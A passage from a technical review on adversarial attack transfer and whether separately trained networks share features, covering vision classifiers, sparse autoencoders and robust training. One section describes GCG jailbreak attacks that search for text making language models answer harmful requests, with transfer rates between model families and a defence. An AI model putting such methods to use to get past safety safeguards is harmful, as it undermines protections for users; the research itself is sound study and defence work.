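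In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues test whether the choice of attack changes the scores. For eight of the networks, scores from PGD had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. PGD scores had a correlation of 0.91 with scores from Patchfool, an attack designed for transformers, when attacks made on ViT-S were tested on the other 68 networks. BIA is the most relevant attack here. It trains a separate network to generate perturbations that disturb a source model's middle layers. Hwang and colleagues describe its result as similar to the others but give no coefficient, and they could use only the source models for which BIA's developers had released generators.

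If that result holds up, it suggests that attacks on middle layers and attacks on the output transfer well between much the same pairs of networks. Feature disruption would then add little to a comparison based on labels. But Hwang and colleagues counted only wrong labels in the target, even for BIA. They did not measure whether the attack changed the target's middle-layer activations, which is the information a feature disruption attack could add.

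### Language models within and across families

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity with attack transfer in language models. The attack was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a string of text that makes the source model answer a harmful request. The researchers measured CKA between the models' middle layers on harmful prompts and correlated it with the success rate of transferred attacks, averaged over both directions for each pair.

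Within families of related models, the rank correlation between representational similarity and attack transfer was +0.91. Across families, it was −0.34, so more similar models tended to exchange attacks less successfully. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 across them.

The high correlation among same-family pairs could come mostly from differences between families. It is based on 26 pairs in three families, and 15 of those are pairs of Mistral descendants. Every Mistral pair has a CKA that rounds to 1.00, while scores in the other two families go down to 0.92. Several Mistral models are also easy to attack, while Llama-3, in another family, resists nearly every attack. If all 15 Mistral pairs ranked above the other 11 on both CKA and transfer, with no relation inside either group, the rank correlation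 would still average about 0.73. The reported value is higher, so there is probably some relation within the groups too.

The researchers left out Hermes-2, a Mistral descendant. Its attacks transferred well to related models, but attacks made on those models seldom worked on Hermes-2. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78. The researchers also placed Baichuan2 in the Llama family because its representations were similar, although it isn't descended from Llama.

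Differences in robustness probably explain the negative correlation across families as well. One of the other measures, representational similarity analysis, compares how two models rank pairs of prompts by distance. On this measure, Llama models score 0.72 to 0.84 with the Qwen and Yi models, but Mistral models score 0.08 to 0.14 with any of them. Mistral models are also easy to attack, which raises the average success rate of these dissimilar pairs.

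Attack transfer between Llama-3 and Mistral-7B depended heavily on direction. Attacks computed on Llama-3 succeeded 31% of the time on Mistral-7B, though only 5% of the time on Llama-3 itself. Attacks computed on Mistral-7B succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-3. A symmetric score such as CKA can't reflect this difference because it has the same value in both directions.

Comparing attacks on a single target removes differences in target robustness. The success rates in *AnchorRep* for attacks on Mistral-7B average 36% from its six relatives and 34% from 13 other models. Across these 19 sources, the rank correlation between success and representational similarity, calculated from the paper's tables, is about 0.30. It would need to reach about 0.46 before chance became an unlikely explanation. For this target, a near-identical representation gave the attacker little advantage, although differences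 in the strength of the sources' attacks could hide a real relation.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used a measure of transfer that depends less on the target's overall robustness. They gave 20 models a fixed set of prompts designed to break safeguards. For each pair, they checked whether the prompts that worked best on one model were also the ones that succeeded on the other. A weak target doesn't automatically score highly, because the score depends on how the prompts rank rather than how many succeed. They measured similarity with a version of the nearest-neighbour Jaccard score, computed on ordinary prompts.

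No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. For this kind of attack, similar representations seem nearly sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relation may be somewhat weaker in new models, since Angell and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted transfer. The prompts were also computed without using either model in the pair, so the test shows that similar models have similar weaknesses, but it doesn't show that an attack fitted to one model's internal features will transfer to another.

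A correlation can't show whether changing the similarity would change the transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this by training models to lower their CKA with another model on harmful prompts. The success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral-7B fell from about 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed the model's representations towards those that precede a refusal, which could protect it without a change in similarity. Across five models and five kinds of attack, the training reduced the success of attacks computed directly on the defended model in 21 of 25 cases. Those attacks don't depend on similarity to another model, so at least some of the protection must be more general. Lowering CKA without the other training terms also stopped nearly all attacks, but it damaged the model's answers to harmless requests. The researchers count garbled answers as failed attacks, so a model that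 can no longer write coherently would appear well protected.

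## Does transfer show that separately trained networks learn the same features?

Transfer fits the universality hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because two networks can fail on the same altered image for different internal reasons. Direct comparisons show that separately trained networks share some features, but many single units have no counterpart in the other network. Even the best tools for finding features give different results when researchers apply them twice to the same network.

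### What the universality hypothesis claims

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that start from different random weights end up with largely the same features. Under their definition, individual features may be similar, or small groups of features may span similar low-dimensional spaces. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed more broadly that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features connected by weights.

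Olah's group supported the claim with two kinds of unit that appear in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. One kind detects curves, and the other detects a boundary between fine and coarse texture. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such simple features are typical. They also warned that different features can be highly correlated, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies.

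Two networks can share features in at least four senses:

- They have the same neurons if each unit in one has a counterpart in the other. The fur-and-wheels networks are alike in this way, since they differ only in the order of their units.
- They have the same feature directions if each feature corresponds to some weighted combination of units. A network whose two units computed fur plus wheels and fur minus wheels would have no fur unit, but half the sum of its units would still give fur.
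- They have the same subspace if their features span the same space, even when the individual directions differ. Suppose two networks each store three features in a plane, one at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the other at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets span the plane, but every direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of only 0.5.
- They have the same function if they give the same output for every input, whatever happens in between.

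Label transfer is most directly evidence about the functions two networks compute, because it depends only on how each network's output responds to a change in the pixels. Tramèr's logistic regression had no middle layers, yet its decision boundary was close to a neural network's. Transfer alone therefore doesn't show that two networks share neurons or directions.

### How many neurons have a counterpart

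Li and colleagues trained four AlexNet-based networks on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They also trained linear maps to predict one network's activations from the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights towards zero.

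| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Lowest error of a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.162 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.337 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.383 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.423 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.436 |

The strongest penalty, which presumably removed nearly all the weights, produced errors of about 0.5. The maps for the last three layers were therefore not much better than predicting nothing. Li and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but suggested that the maps might have trained badly. The maps for the first two layers worked well with few connections, using an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit in the first layer and 2.5 in the second.

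The researchers concluded from these results that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the specific units that span them. The sparse maps support this only for the first two layers. Attacks on features tend to transfer best from intermediate layers, where Li's networks also had the fewest matching units. These networks had the same architecture, data and task, which should have favoured agreement.

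### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

Matching single units may be the wrong approach, since a feature can be spread over several of them. Many researchers now look for feature directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activations.

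Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training a sparse autoencoder twice produces the same features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the activations of one language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then matched features between the autoencoders to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. About 33,000 features were compared on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 42% were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. The proportion of features unique to one autoencoder fell slowly as more autoencoders were added. With nine of them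 on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. This test was easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's on Pythia, because the autoencoders had half as many features and the researchers compared only decoder directions.

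Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to things like punctuation and word fragments. A raw count of matches may therefore understate how much of the important structure is reproducible.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features of different autoencoders lie in the same region of the layer's space, even though their directions differ, as in the example with three features in a plane. To test this, they trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their directions in one autoencoder, and it worked nearly as well on another. But the region's effective number of dimensions is about 59% to 65% of the layer's total, and even two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal.

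The matching method can also make agreement look stronger than it is. A one-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, however poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that encoder and decoder matchings can agree on many partners while far fewer pairs are strongly aligned. Even a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that two features have the same effect on the network's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also compares how edits to matched features change the output of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. The share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11, perhaps partly because fewer layers remain between the edit and the output.

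All of these figures come from autoencoders trained on the same network, so they don't directly measure whether two networks share features. But they limit how much overlap a comparison of two networks could find. If a second network had exactly the same features as Pythia, Paulo and Belrose's procedure would probably match only about 42% of them. A low score between different networks could therefore be due to the procedure as much as to differences between the networks.

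Murphy and Brostow provide better evidence for shared directions. They translated word directions between independently developed language models and checked the effects on the output. But they derived each direction from a word that both models can produce, which made the directions easy to pair. The features that an attack disturbs in a middle layer don't come with words that could be used to pair them.

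### Attacks on single channels

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, argue from transfer to shared neurons. They began with two attacks that train a generator, a network that turns any image into an altered one in a single pass. One is BIA, which Hwang and colleagues also used. The other is LTP (Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations). Both disturb an entire middle layer of the source model. LTP trains its generator to maximise

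‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the layer's representation and x′ is the altered image. BIA instead minimises the cosine between the two representations.

Nakka and Alahi found that LTP mostly disturbed a few channels, although its objective covers every channel. In the layer they studied in VGG-16, one of the 512 channels changed a great deal, a handful changed moderately and about 424 stayed largely untouched. The eight most disturbed channels all responded to similar circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every image. The squared distance encourages this concentration because shifting one channel by 10 units adds 100 to the objective, while shifting ten channels by one unit each adds only 10.

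Nakka and Alahi's alternative, Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), trains a separate generator for each channel, using the same squared distance but computing it on that channel alone. They trained all 512 generators briefly on about 3% of the ImageNet training set, then fully trained the 40 that transferred best to DenseNet121. They tested the attacks on 5,000 images and 41 target models with a budget of 10/255. The last two columns of the table count an attack on an image as successful if any of 10 generators, or any of 40, fooled the target model.

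| Target models | Best earlier attack | NAT, one generator | NAT, 10 | NAT, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5% (LTP) | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 35.4% (LTP) | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% (BIA) | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |

The first two columns are the fair comparison, because the earlier attacks had only one attempt per image. In those columns, NAT improved on the best earlier attack in all three groups, though BIA did slightly better on AlexNet and two of the transformers.

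### Do the results show that neurons are shared?

Nakka and Alahi conclude from the convolutional results that "the underlying neuron representations within the models are similar". One reason for caution is that they tested the 40 channels, about 8% of the layer, that had already transferred best to another network, DenseNet121. DenseNet121 was also one of the 16 convolutional targets, but including it hardly affected the average. Without it, NAT fools the other 15 models 83.6% of the time and LTP 70.6%.

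Nakka and Alahi answer part of this objection by repeating the selection with other models. Choosing the 40 channels by their success on ResNet152, or on VGG-16 itself, changed the fooling rate by at most two percentage points in any of the three groups. Selection on VGG-16 uses no information about other networks, so the attack doesn't depend on prior access to a target. These rates come from 40 attempts per image, which could hide differences among the convolutional models. But they also report that the top-ranked generator beat the earlier attacks with a single attempt, whichever model they used for the selection.

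Of the 40 channels that transferred best to DenseNet121, 32 are also among the best 40 for ResNet152, and 20 are among the best 40 for VGG-16 itself. Chance would produce an overlap of about three. Some channels are therefore reliably better to attack than others, across quite different networks. This could mean that many networks share a core of VGG-16's features, or equally that some textures disrupt most convolutional networks.

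In the ablation, all 512 generators had high fooling rates on VGG-16 after the brief training, but some transferred to DenseNet121 better than others. Nakka and Alahi attribute the uniformly high rates on VGG-16 to overfitting to that model. The results therefore support at most the claim that some of VGG-16's channels are shared.

A more basic problem is that the fooling rate measures only changes in the target's label. Nakka and Alahi report no activations from the target models. They show that each generator's pattern resembles the images that most activate its channel in VGG-16, but this doesn't link the pattern to any neuron in DenseNet121. The target might have failed because a matching neuron's activation changed, or because a strong texture over the whole image disturbed hundreds of unrelated features. The attack may not even isolate one channel in VGG-16, because its objective doesn't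 limit changes to the other 511.

The differences between targets suggest that the patterns exploit something more specific than poor accuracy. AlexNet had the lowest accuracy on clean images, 57%, but its fooling rate was 49.8%, compared with 89.1% for the much more accurate ResNet152. The low rates for transformers suggest that the patterns exploit something found mainly in convolutional networks. A shared sensitivity to local texture would explain this even if the networks had no matching neurons.

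A researcher could test the inference directly with Li's method. They would first use ordinary photographs to find the unit in DenseNet121 that correlates best with the attacked channel in VGG-16. If that unit and the channel represent the same feature, the altered images should change the unit's activation more than they change the activations of other units in its layer.

### Overlapping features as a cause of transfer

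A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Olah and colleagues described this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a car detector but the next spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues propose that such overlaps create directions that attacks can exploit, and that networks with the same overlaps are vulnerable to the same attacks.

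Their example is a network with three inputs, each measuring the evidence for one class, and a layer of only two units. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (0.71, 0.71). The layer adds up these directions, weighted by the inputs, and the score for a class is the dot product of its direction with this sum. To make class 2 beat class 1, an attacker pushes the layer along class 2's direction minus class 1's, which is (−1, 1). The best change to each input is proportional to the dot product of its direction with (−1, 1). This gives (−1, 1, 0) for the three inputs, so the attack doesn't change the third.

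Now suppose a second network stores class 3 at (0.71, −0.71). The best attack becomes (−1, 1, −1.41). Half of its squared length comes from lowering the evidence for class 3, which is irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. The attack includes class 3 only because class 3's direction overlaps positively with class 1's and negatively with class 2's. Both networks use the same two-dimensional space, so sharing a subspace isn't enough to give them the same best attack.

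In general, if W is the matrix that maps the inputs to the layer, and u and v are the directions that the network uses to score the original class and the attacker's chosen class, the best small perturbation is proportional to

Wᵀ(v − u).

Stevinson and colleagues then prove that rotating the whole arrangement changes nothing. If a second network has QW in place of W, and Qu and Qv in place of u and v, where Q is a rotation or reflection, then

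(QW)ᵀ(Qv − Qu) = WᵀQᵀQ(v − u) = Wᵀ(v − u),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The two networks have the same best attack although their activations look different.

The proposition is correct but supports a weaker conclusion about features than it may seem to. Rotating both the input map and all the scoring directions also leaves every score unchanged, so the two networks compute the same function. By Gupta's theorem, computing the same function is enough to guarantee that they share every input attack. Identical overlaps are therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary, as we saw with the networks whose features were (3x₁, x₂) and (0.3x₁, x₂).

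### The toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small linear networks. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. Networks that passed this evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes still reached over 95% accuracy. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct label. When the layer had as many units as classes, so that its features did not need to overlap, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. When the features did overlap, the perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted to work best.

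The researchers varied the overlaps by changing which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. Within each condition, they trained ten networks starting from different random weights and compared all 45 pairs. The table gives the correlation between the networks' patterns of overlap, for six classes in two units and for 90 classes in 30 units, and the average share of attacks that transferred.

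| Inputs active together | Similarity, 6 in 2 | Similarity, 90 in 30 | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent inputs) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

The 5% figure is the most striking because those networks had the same architecture and solved the same task. Networks can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still have almost no successful attacks in common. When the data constrained how features were arranged, the networks converged on similar overlaps and their attacks transferred, but without that constraint each network learned its own arrangement.

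But the researchers varied the overlaps only indirectly, by changing the training data. The inputs in the three conditions also differ in how many classes tend to be active at once, which could affect transfer in other ways. Checking whether attacks transferred more between pairs with more similar overlaps within a single condition would help to rule this out. The experiment also can't separate shared features from shared function. In these networks a class's scoring direction is nearly the same as its input direction, so the overlaps almost completely determine the scores, and two networks with the same overlaps are nearly identical.

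### From toy networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on four sets of small photographs, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between the classes' scoring directions to predict an attack's side effects, such as whether an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car will also raise the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects fell from 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer to 0.16 with ten. ResNet-50 and a third architecture showed the same trend.

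Part of this trend follows from the set-up. In a layer with two units, a representation can move in only two dimensions, so any push from "truck" towards "car" must change the other scores in a fairly predictable way. With ten units, the class directions hardly overlap, so there are few side effects to predict.

The researchers also trained each network with five random seeds and found that the overlap patterns had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds, depending on the dataset and layer width. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were closer together. This is direct evidence that separately trained networks can arrange the same class directions similarly. However, the labels identify those directions in advance, and the researchers don't report whether attacks transferred between these networks. The link from shared overlaps to transfer matters most for universality, and the evidence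 for this link comes from the toy networks.

Another of their results suggests that overlap between class directions explains little of the vulnerability of real classifiers. Widening the layer from two units to ten cut the average overlap on CIFAR-10 from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the low accuracy at every width as evidence that limited capacity isn't the cause. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Overlaps in earlier layers might account for the remaining vulnerability, but the experiment didn't measure them.

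The shared arrangement disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 after it had been trained on millions of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy came close to 100%, and the classes spread out almost evenly, in a different order for each seed. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange the classes similarly because they confuse the same pairs, and that a network which confuses almost nothing has no such pattern to learn. If the superposition account holds for the last layer, attacks should transfer less readily between the fine-tuned networks than between those trained only on CIFAR-10. This would be a useful test because the fine-tuned networks are more accurate but have less similar overlaps.

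To extend the account to middle layers, researchers would need a way to find unlabelled features there. Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt with sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked whether attacked images still fooled the model. The replacement restored the correct label for only 1% to 2% of the images at layers 2, 5 and 8, and for 11% at layer 11. The reconstructed features therefore keep most of what makes the attack work, and a researcher could use them to see which features an attack changes within one network. Comparing them with another network's features would still be difficult, because Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders can learn different features even when trained on the same activations.

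## Do adversarially trained networks share more of their representations?

Two adversarially trained networks usually respond to altered images much more similarly than two standard networks do, at least when both were trained with the same method. Some researchers conclude that robust training leads networks to learn the same features. Much of their evidence comes from the target network's activations, so it is more direct than most of the transfer results above, which rely on labels.

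In adversarial training, a developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The training budget is the maximum size of those attacks, which most of the studies below measure as the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An ImageNet input usually has 150,528 values, so a budget of 3 spread evenly changes each by about 2/255, and a budget of 0.1 changes each by less than a tenth of 1/255.

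### Making one image look like another to the source

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested feature transfer with a version of Sabour's guide-image attack. Suppose the starting image y₀ shows a toucan and the guide x shows a truck. The attack changes the toucan by up to 16/255 per value to minimise

‖F(x) − F(y₀ + δ)‖,

where F is the source's representation just before the classification layer. The researchers then gave the truck and the altered toucan to a target network and computed the cosine between its two representations. Both vectors come from the target, so the test doesn't require any matching of units between networks.

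The experiment used ResNet-50 sources with ten levels of robustness. Combining 10 guides with 990 starting images gave 9,900 pairs for each source. The table gives the average cosine in six of the 12 targets, none of which had adversarial training.

| Target | Standard source | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
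| Xception | 0.462 | 0.531 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that representations transfer poorly from standard source networks, with DenseNet-121 as a partial exception, and well from slightly robust ones (adversarially trained with budgets of about 0.03 to 1). They suggest that attacks on standard networks change the labels other networks predict through only a few fragile features that the networks share.

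The absolute scores are hard to interpret without the baseline cosine for unaltered pairs, which the main results don't include. In many of these networks the activations can't be negative, so even unrelated images have a positive cosine. The most robust source gives a rough ceiling for the baseline, since its attack is unlikely to have made the pairs less alike. For DenseNet-121, that ceiling is 0.584, so the standard source probably raised the cosine by at least 0.09, and the source with a budget of 0.1 by at least 0.14. For CLIP, the lowest score is the standard source's 0.529, which may be just the baseline. Slight robustness improves the score for all 12 targets, but a cosine of 0.2 in ViT is still a poor match.

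Label transfer also improved when an adversarially trained source, with a budget of 0.1, replaced a standard one. For attacks that raised a chosen class's score, success rose from 40.0% to 78.8% on VGG16 and from 3.9% to 33.4% on ViT. The gain was smallest on DenseNet-121, from 77.9% to 84.0%, which was also the target to which the standard source's representations had transferred best.

Transfer fell again when the source was very robust. Springer and colleagues think that such a source doesn't use many of the fragile features that standard targets use, so attacks on it don't change those features. But every attack had the same budget, and a very robust network's representation is harder to change, so the altered toucan may have matched the truck less closely in the source. Attacks on adversarially trained targets offer some evidence against this second explanation. Attacks from standard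 sources failed on these targets, and success rose as the source became more robust, which would be surprising if robust sources only produced weaker attacks.

The point at which robustness stops helping depends on the attack. When the attack was designed to raise the chosen class's score, a source trained with a budget of 1 did worse than one trained with 0.1 on all eight convolutional targets in the comparison. When the attack used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the source trained with a budget of 1 did better on six of the eight.

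### Inverted images

*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) studied how similar different architectures are. Springer and Kenyon worked on both papers, so the two aren't fully independent. The group wanted to avoid the problem of features that always occur together, like the dog fur and dog ears in the earlier example.

They solved this by comparing networks on inverted images. The researcher starts from a seed image of one class and changes it until network A represents it like a target image of another class. The search is the same as in the representation-matching attack, except that the change doesn't have to be small. *a better index of similarity*, Jones's own walkthrough, describes a network that recognises cats only by their tails. Inverting a cat from a toucan seed gives a toucan with a cat's tail. A second network that recognises cats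 by their ears doesn't respond to this image, so the comparison exposes the difference. The seed has to come from another class because a cat seed might already have ears.

Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average CKA on ordinary photographs was 0.67. Similarity on inverted images was much lower, but it increased as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues therefore proposed a modified universality hypothesis, in which architectures converge on similar features under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. If this is right, studying one robust network could reveal a good deal about many others.

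### Shared invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a closely related score, Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR). They start from random noise and search for images X′ that network A represents almost exactly as it represents the photographs X. They then give both sets to network B and compute

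STIR = CKA(B(X), B(X′)).

A high score means that B also represents the two sets of images similarly, so it shares A's invariances, which are the changes that have little effect on A's representations. Swapping A and B can change the score because A determines the images.

The two measures can give different answers, although Jones's walkthrough calls them the same. Jones's group compares two networks on one set of images, while STIR compares one network's responses to two sets. The small networks with identical functions, whose CKA was only 0.20, would have a STIR of 1, because any two images that match in A also match in B. The pair with different strongest axes would also have a STIR of 1, even though A's attack transferred poorly to B, because both networks respond to every direction in the input and so only the original image produces an exact match. STIR shows whether networks ignore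 the same changes, but it can miss large differences in how strongly they respond to other changes.

Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, with and without adversarial training at a budget of 1. In the table, the source is the network used to find X′, and CKA is the ordinary similarity score between the two networks on photographs.

| Source and target | STIR | CKA |
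|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 0.562 and 0.605 | 0.967 |
| Robust to robust | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Robust to standard | 0.509 | 0.536 |
| Standard to robust | 0.405 | 0.536 |

CKA gives the standard pair a slightly higher score than the robust pair, while STIR scores the robust pair much higher. The networks' labels are consistent with the STIR scores. The two robust networks gave the same label to about 90% of the matched images, while the two standard networks did so for only 35% or 52%, depending on which network was the source. Robust training also raised the scores between ResNets and VGG networks. Shared invariance fell in the later layers of standard networks but stayed high throughout robust ones.

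### The hypothesis on other datasets

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (October 2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested whether the modified hypothesis depends on CKA or on ImageNet. They compared convolutional networks trained at the same budget on ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes), ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset) and CIFAR-10. The budgets ranged from 0 to 3 on the two ImageNet datasets and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They measured similarity with CKA, Procrustes, nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity and Representation Topology Divergence, which compares how the points in two representations connect into clusters and loops.

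On ImageNet-1k, all four measures rose with robustness, so the original result wasn't specific to CKA. On ordinary images from ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, only the Jaccard score had a significant rank correlation with robustness. Similarity on ImageNet-100 was high at every budget, which left less room for an increase. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in all three datasets.

The CIFAR-10 result is less certain because the networks varied so much in quality, and the poorly trained ones could hide a trend. Without adversarial training, their accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 94.2%, while Gupta's ten ResNet-18s all reached about 95%. At a budget of 1, the range was 57.5% to 86.1%. But Nanda's standard CIFAR-10 networks already had a CKA of 0.967, and robust training didn't raise it, so there may be little for the ordinary score to detect on this dataset.

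Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found that as networks became more robust, their predictions agreed less on ordinary images but more on inverted ones. The drop on ordinary images further complicates the hypothesis that robust networks converge, because networks that had converged completely should label those images alike.

Lower accuracy explains some of the fall in agreement. Two networks that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of images, while two that are 60% accurate need to agree on only 20%. On ImageNet-1k, ResNet-18's accuracy dropped from 69.8% to 53.1% at the highest budget, and the other architectures lost accuracy too. The researchers checked the limits that accuracy places on agreement and found that robust networks could have agreed much more than they did, although their agreement rose as a share of the possible range. The fall in agreement therefore rules out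 identical behaviour, but it doesn't show that the networks were becoming less similar.

The disagreements didn't seem to come from the representations. In the most robust ImageNet-1k networks, three of the four measures gave higher similarity on images that two networks labelled differently than on images they labelled the same. On the Jaccard score, the difference was less than one neighbour out of ten. The researchers then replaced each network's classification layer with a new one and trained only that layer for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). The new layers lowered accuracy, but agreement rose above that of both the original robust networks and the standard networks, except in pairs involving ResNet-18.

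Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich suggest that the original classification layers had too little time to converge after the representations settled. Another possibility is that the new layers trained on ordinary images, which were also the test images, while the old ones had trained on attacked images. The researchers report no results for standard networks with retrained layers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on robust representations.

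### Robust networks as sources of attacks

If robust networks respond to the same changes, attacks on one should work well on another. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested this in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) with four small source architectures and eight larger targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Their attack, Momentum Integrated Gradient, estimates each pixel's influence by averaging gradients as the image brightens from black to normal. They allowed changes of up to 16/255 and used 2,000 ImageNet images.

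The table gives the targets' average accuracy before and after the attack. The clean averages and the last column are calculated from the paper's results for individual networks.

| Source and target | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust to standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
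| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2%, but that figure partly reflects the robust targets' lower accuracy before the attack. In percentage points, robust sources did about the same damage to standard targets (51.7) as to robust ones (51.2). Robust training cut the damage from standard sources from 45.4 points to 16.2, so it is more surprising that it gave so little protection against robust sources. However, the targets had trained against changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's budget, so the result doesn't show that robust sources can defeat robust training when the changes are no larger than those used in training.

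Robust sources didn't always produce stronger attacks. Attacks generated from standard DenseNet121 reduced standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while those from robust DenseNet121 reduced it only to 12.0%. The standard source was also more effective in the other two same-family pairs, EfficientNet-B0 to B7 and ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. Closely related standard networks apparently share some weaknesses that robust training removes from the source.

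### Shared features or coarser changes?

Attacks may transfer so readily between robust networks because the networks have learned the same features. They may also transfer because attacks on robust networks make coarser, more meaningful changes that would disturb any network. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reports that images with similar robust representations also have similar content. To make a robust network represent a toucan as a truck, an attack may therefore have to add something truck-like to the picture. Other networks could respond to that addition even if they recognise trucks differently. Awad and colleagues support this second explanation with maps of influential pixels in an ostrich image. The robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, and the standard one on feather texture and patches of background. These maps are only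 illustrations, and they don't show what the attacks changed in the targets.

A source network can get a high STIR score without having learned any features. If it simply copied its input, only the original photograph would match itself, and every target represents two identical images identically, so STIR would be 1 for any target. In the experiments, though, the score was high only when both networks were robust. Robust sources may preserve more of the picture, but that alone can't explain the high scores, because images matched to them should then work on standard targets too, and the score there was only 0.509. The stability of robust targets can't explain the high scores either, since a robust target scored only 0.405 on images matched to a standard source.

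The attack results also show that coarse changes don't disturb every network in the same way. Robust targets lost a much smaller share of their accuracy than standard targets did when the attack came from a standard source, but a larger share when it came from a robust one, so no single ranking of targets by fragility fits both results. Architecture still matters among robust networks. Of the eight robust targets, ViT-Base kept the most accuracy under attacks from each of the three convolutional sources (16.8% to 21.5%) and the least under attacks from ViT-Tiny (6.9%).

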